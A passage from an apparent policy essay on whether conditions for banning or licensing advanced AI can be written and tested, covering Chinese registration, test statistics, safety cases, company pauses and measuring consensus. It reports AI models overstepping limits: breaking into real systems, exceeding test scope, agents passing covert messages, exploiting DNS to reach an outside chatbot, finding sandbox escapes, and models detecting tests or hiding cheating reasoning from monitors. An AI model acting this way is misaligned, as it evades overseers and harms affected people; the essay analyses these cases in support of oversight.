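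The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not of rejected ones, so outsiders cannot calculate how often it rejects applicants. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's first attempt had failed for reasons that were not very clear, and that it had to ask other companies what to change. It passed on the second attempt, after months. Applicants may therefore have to guess what officials want, even though the pass marks are published. Opponents of licensing fear that officials will use it to control what chatbots tell people, and in China such control is a large part of the system's declared purpose.

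The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory does not have to register to train, test or use a model internally, nor does a company that sells its service only abroad. A Chinese company could therefore build a model capable of severe cyberattacks and use it for its own research without needing the CAC's permission under these measures. Because the measures cover services, it is unclear how far they apply to a developer that only publishes a model's weights for download.

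The American order of June 12 imposed stricter limits within the company, barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models until the exemption of June 26 covered Mythos. Rozenshtein warned that such a restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

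## Whether safety conditions for AI can be written and tested

China's registration standard sets numerical pass marks for chatbots, and the American order against Fable had no published test. Neither provides a test for whether a model could cause a catastrophe. A ban that lasts until AI is safe needs such a test, and so does a license that developers earn by showing that their models are safe. If nobody can write a usable one, the choice between a ban and a license matters much less.

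A safety condition could require a *test result* for one model, such as Anthropic's figure that Fable's new classifier blocks a particular technique in over 99% of cases. It could require a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. Or it could require a *field-wide judgment*, such as the "broad scientific consensus" in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Scientists would presumably base a consensus on safety cases, which rely partly on test results, so weak tests are a problem for all three.

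### How much a clean test proves

The calculation for accident-free recombinant DNA clones also works for AI tests. If a model fails dangerously in a share $p$ of tasks and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ trials go well drops to 5% when

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they need about 3 million such trials.

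A failure limit of 0.1% is good enough for rude answers, but it is far too high for failures that could shut down a power grid, because a model that handles a million tasks a day could stay within it and still fail 1,000 times a day. Running three million trials is practical when each one is a short question, but not when each one takes a team of AI agents a week.

Three thousand trials may also provide less evidence than they seem to. If testers write 30 scenarios and try a hundred wordings of each, a model that passes one wording of a scenario will probably pass the others. The trials then provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, which, even with no failures, can only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

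Failure rates also depend on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 test records found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about 21%, though with so few runs the true rate could easily be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The two results cover different models and different kinds of misbehavior, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a regulator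 who had seen only the first would have been badly unprepared for the second.

Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of records that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That is enough data to reveal very rare failures, if the scan recognizes them.

A test result applies only to the system that the testers examined. Developers and customers keep changing models, which Carpenter and Ezell raise as a problem for approval, and it is just as serious a problem for statistical testing. A new tool or a longer task can produce failures that could not have occurred in the original tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few employees used a model trained for long-running tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed, and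 OpenAI paused access. A strict regulator could restart the count after every change, but a model updated monthly would then need 36 million trials a year to keep its limit of one in a million.

The calculation is invalid if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. If a model recognizes 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only about 30 of 3,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, so the limit is again about 10% instead of 0.1%. Testers can't correct for this unless they know how often the model recognizes a test, and if it recognized every test, they couldn't set a limit.

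The second International AI Safety Report, which a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. The panel warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release. The evaluation group METR (2026) raised a similar concern about the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which check whether the model pursues the aims its developer intended.

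### What a safety case adds

Since no realistic number of tests can rule out a very rare catastrophe, developers need other reasons to think one unlikely. They can argue that a model is too weak to do the damage, that safeguards would stop it, or that its training has left it with no tendency to try. A safety case organizes these arguments by dividing a general claim about safety into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check.

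AI developers have only recently begun to write these arguments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models helping to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is much more elaborate. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including these:

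- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide
- severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behavior, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely
- if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe
- the report has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong

The second claim has four supports, including experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests. Readers can therefore see which part of the argument they doubt, which they could not do with a single test score.

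A law that used words like "very unlikely" would have to attach numbers to them. Suppose one examiner reads the wording as a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. If a misaligned model would certainly attempt something catastrophic, the risk is $0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.8\%$. Another examiner reads the same words as 5% and 50%, and gets 2.5%. Under the 1% threshold used earlier, the first would approve the model and the second would refuse it.

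Multiplying the two numbers also assumes the safeguards are as likely to work against a misaligned model as against any other. But a model good enough at deception to pass the alignment tests might also be good at avoiding the monitors, so the true risk could be higher than either examiner thinks.

A safety case's claim to have considered enough dangers is especially hard to check. During OpenAI's July incident, agents that the company meant to keep apart left each other messages on an internal service for storing software packages, and reached the internet through the same service. A safety case that covered only direct communication between agents would have missed this.

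METR's reviews are the best available evidence of how well such arguments hold up. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the catastrophic risk from misalignment was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

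METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change. If anything, Anthropic's veto power makes the criticism more credible, because Anthropic had a reason to soften the criticism but let it stand.

A safety case that depends on a model being weak can support a license for that model, but it doesn't apply to stronger models or show that developers know how to control them. It therefore couldn't justify lifting a ban on superintelligence, which would by definition not be weak.

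METR has found similar gaps in Anthropic's arguments about AI that speeds up research. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk was low in mid-July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The August edition also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among Anthropic's policy changes. A company can have good reasons to redefine a threshold as its models approach it, but a legislature would be unwise to let the company do so alone.

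Secrecy is a further obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A licensing agency could review such evidence in confidence, as the FDA does with drug companies' files. But a condition that requires scientific consensus would not work under such secrecy, because scientists can hardly agree about evidence that only a few of them have seen.

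OpenAI wants safety documents to be required before developers continue the most advanced reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unprecedented complexity. This admission is fairly good evidence that a law demanding a rigorous safety case now would in practice ban the most advanced training.

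### Companies that pause themselves

Some developers have adopted conditional bans of their own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a third version. A critic, Nathan Calvin, says this version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. (Zvi Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi quoted earlier.)

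Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued more generally that a company has far more influence on the rest of the industry's safety practices if it is at the frontier. This has some merit, because a developer that stops alone falls behind rivals that carry on. But almost any company could use the same argument to avoid almost any pause, so it is a better argument for a rule that covers all of them.

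Anthropic told Axios (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026) that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its guardrails prevent the misbehavior that might make a pause necessary. METR's October review gives some reason to doubt the claim about guardrails.

OpenAI did stop some of its work, several times in 2026.

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | What it did or required next |
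|---|---|
| Internal access to a long-running model, before July 20 | Built new tests from the failures it had seen |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks, announced August 18 | Strengthened its research systems and extended monitoring |
| Its largest planned training run, still on hold in August | Smaller runs, to gather more evidence of alignment |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | Found the cause of a leak and blocked it in two independent ways |

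The two August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The September halt is the best documented. An agent working on a search exercise sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours.

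A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff would have to pause a run at once if they could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On these figures, OpenAI missed its deadline by roughly two hours, unless the rule did not cover this exercise.

The condition for restarting was much vaguer. OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted by Beaumont, 2026, in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company itself decided when it was confident enough. It could repair a leak in eleven days, but it could hardly find out in that time whether the models would look for another one.

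OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says that the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training because it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. Frontier training now takes place offline, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The output also stops if that system fails.

The scientists at Asilomar had also relied on containment because they could not measure the hazard. Containment is easier to test than alignment because testers can attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models, when set to break out, found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. OpenAI can close each gap its models find, but tests with today's models can't show that a much stronger one would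 fail to get out. This was less of a problem for the biologists because their bacteria were not becoming more capable.

### Measuring scientific consensus

A legislature that made scientific consensus a condition could measure it by survey, by expert panel or by vote. Survey answers can vary too much with the wording of the question to be a good trigger for a law. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, but the second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely.

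The survey's designers would also have to choose between counting heads and averaging risks. Suppose 80% of scientists put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% and the other 20% put it at 10%. Four out of five then think the risk is well below a 1% threshold, which many people would call broad consensus. But the average estimate is

$$0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% \approx 2.1\%,$$

which is above the threshold. An average gives weight to a worried minority, and it also lets a few people with extreme views keep a ban in place. Asking only whether AI is "safe" would hide the difference, since two scientists could both say yes while one accepted a risk of one in a million and the other a risk of 1%.

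An expert panel can examine evidence and explain disagreements, so it would usually be better than a survey. But finding independent members would be as hard as staffing a licensing agency, and outsiders depend on the developers for access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for four outside groups that examine its models. The rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but OpenAI can redact confidential material from the groups' findings and ask for delays. A panel with power over a ban would need the right to see everything and at least as much independence as these groups have.

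Such a panel would also need evidence from the whole field. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a modest start. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated in its assessment of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, which shows that rivals will sometimes submit to the same examination. However, the assessment covered one month, and no Chinese developer took part.

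A vote gives a definite answer, but a three-quarters rule like the International Whaling Commission's could let a minority of the panel keep an AI ban in place regardless of the evidence.

### Measuring public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults with its statement. The 64% agreement that thezvi reported combined respondents who thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable with those who thought it should never be developed.

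With a sample of that size, chance would shift the 64% by only about two percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that the poll measured support for a ban, while the statement's second condition is about support for ending one. People who answered "never" would presumably not change their minds when scientists reached a consensus. Testing the condition would require a new poll at that point, with a question such as "Most scientists now agree that superintelligence can be built safely. Should companies be allowed to build it?"

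That wording would push people toward yes because it begins with the reassurance, while beginning with the risk of extinction would push them toward no. A law could fix the wording in advance, but both sides would fight over it at that stage.

A petition can't replace a poll, because signers choose themselves and nobody collects signatures from those who disagree. The statement had 32,214 signatures when thezvi wrote about it and has more than twice as many now. A referendum would be more legitimate than a petition or a poll. Oregon already requires a statewide vote before a new nuclear plant can go ahead, but the United States has no procedure for a national referendum, and a national vote would still exclude people in other countries who share the risk. A citizens' panel like Cambridge's review board would know far more than poll respondents by the time it answered, but a legislature would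 have to trust whoever picked its members.

One reader of thezvi's post objected that no technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions. The objection is probably right about public buy-in before a technology exists. People accepted cars and phones by buying them, after they could see what the products did. They can't see what superintelligence does before somebody builds it, so the public would be judging a forecast, and its answer would depend heavily on whose forecast it trusted.

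### Vague conditions and precise ones

Vague conditions are difficult to enforce. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told Beaumont. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The decision looks responsible, but outsiders can't tell what the bar was or whether OpenAI will apply the same one to its next model. The 30-minute rule, by contrast, was precise enough that anyone who knew the times of the September leak could see that OpenAI had apparently broken it.

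Vagueness also leaves officials without guidance. Anthropic pointed out after the Fable order that governments have no agreed standard for when a bypass of a model's safeguards is serious enough to act on. It proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
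- how easily other people could find it

These would have helped in June, but comparing new models with existing tools has a weakness as a permanent rule. If each new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the last, every release looks like a small step, but after ten releases attackers have tools about 2.6 times as useful. A fixed limit would prevent this.

If conditions are precise, however, companies know exactly what to aim at. Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. AI developers could unintentionally produce a similar result by training a model until it passed a safety test.

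For example, a regulator might require that a model almost never write down an intention to cheat while it reasons through a problem. But OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it does write this down. A developer could meet the requirement by training the model to leave such thoughts out, which would improve its score while making it more dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to make such concealment less likely.

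A partial solution is to publish the standard but keep the test secret. The law could specify which failures matter and the highest acceptable rate for each, while independent examiners write the questions and change them often. This prevents developers from training on the answers, but a model could still detect that it is being tested.

Drug law avoids both extremes by requiring "substantial evidence", which sets no numerical threshold but lets companies know in advance what kind of study will count. Legislators could write a similar rule for AI today, but no study can yet show examiners how a model much stronger than the present ones will behave. Examiners who applied the rule honestly could approve models too weak to cause a catastrophe, but would have to refuse the first model strong enough to cause one.
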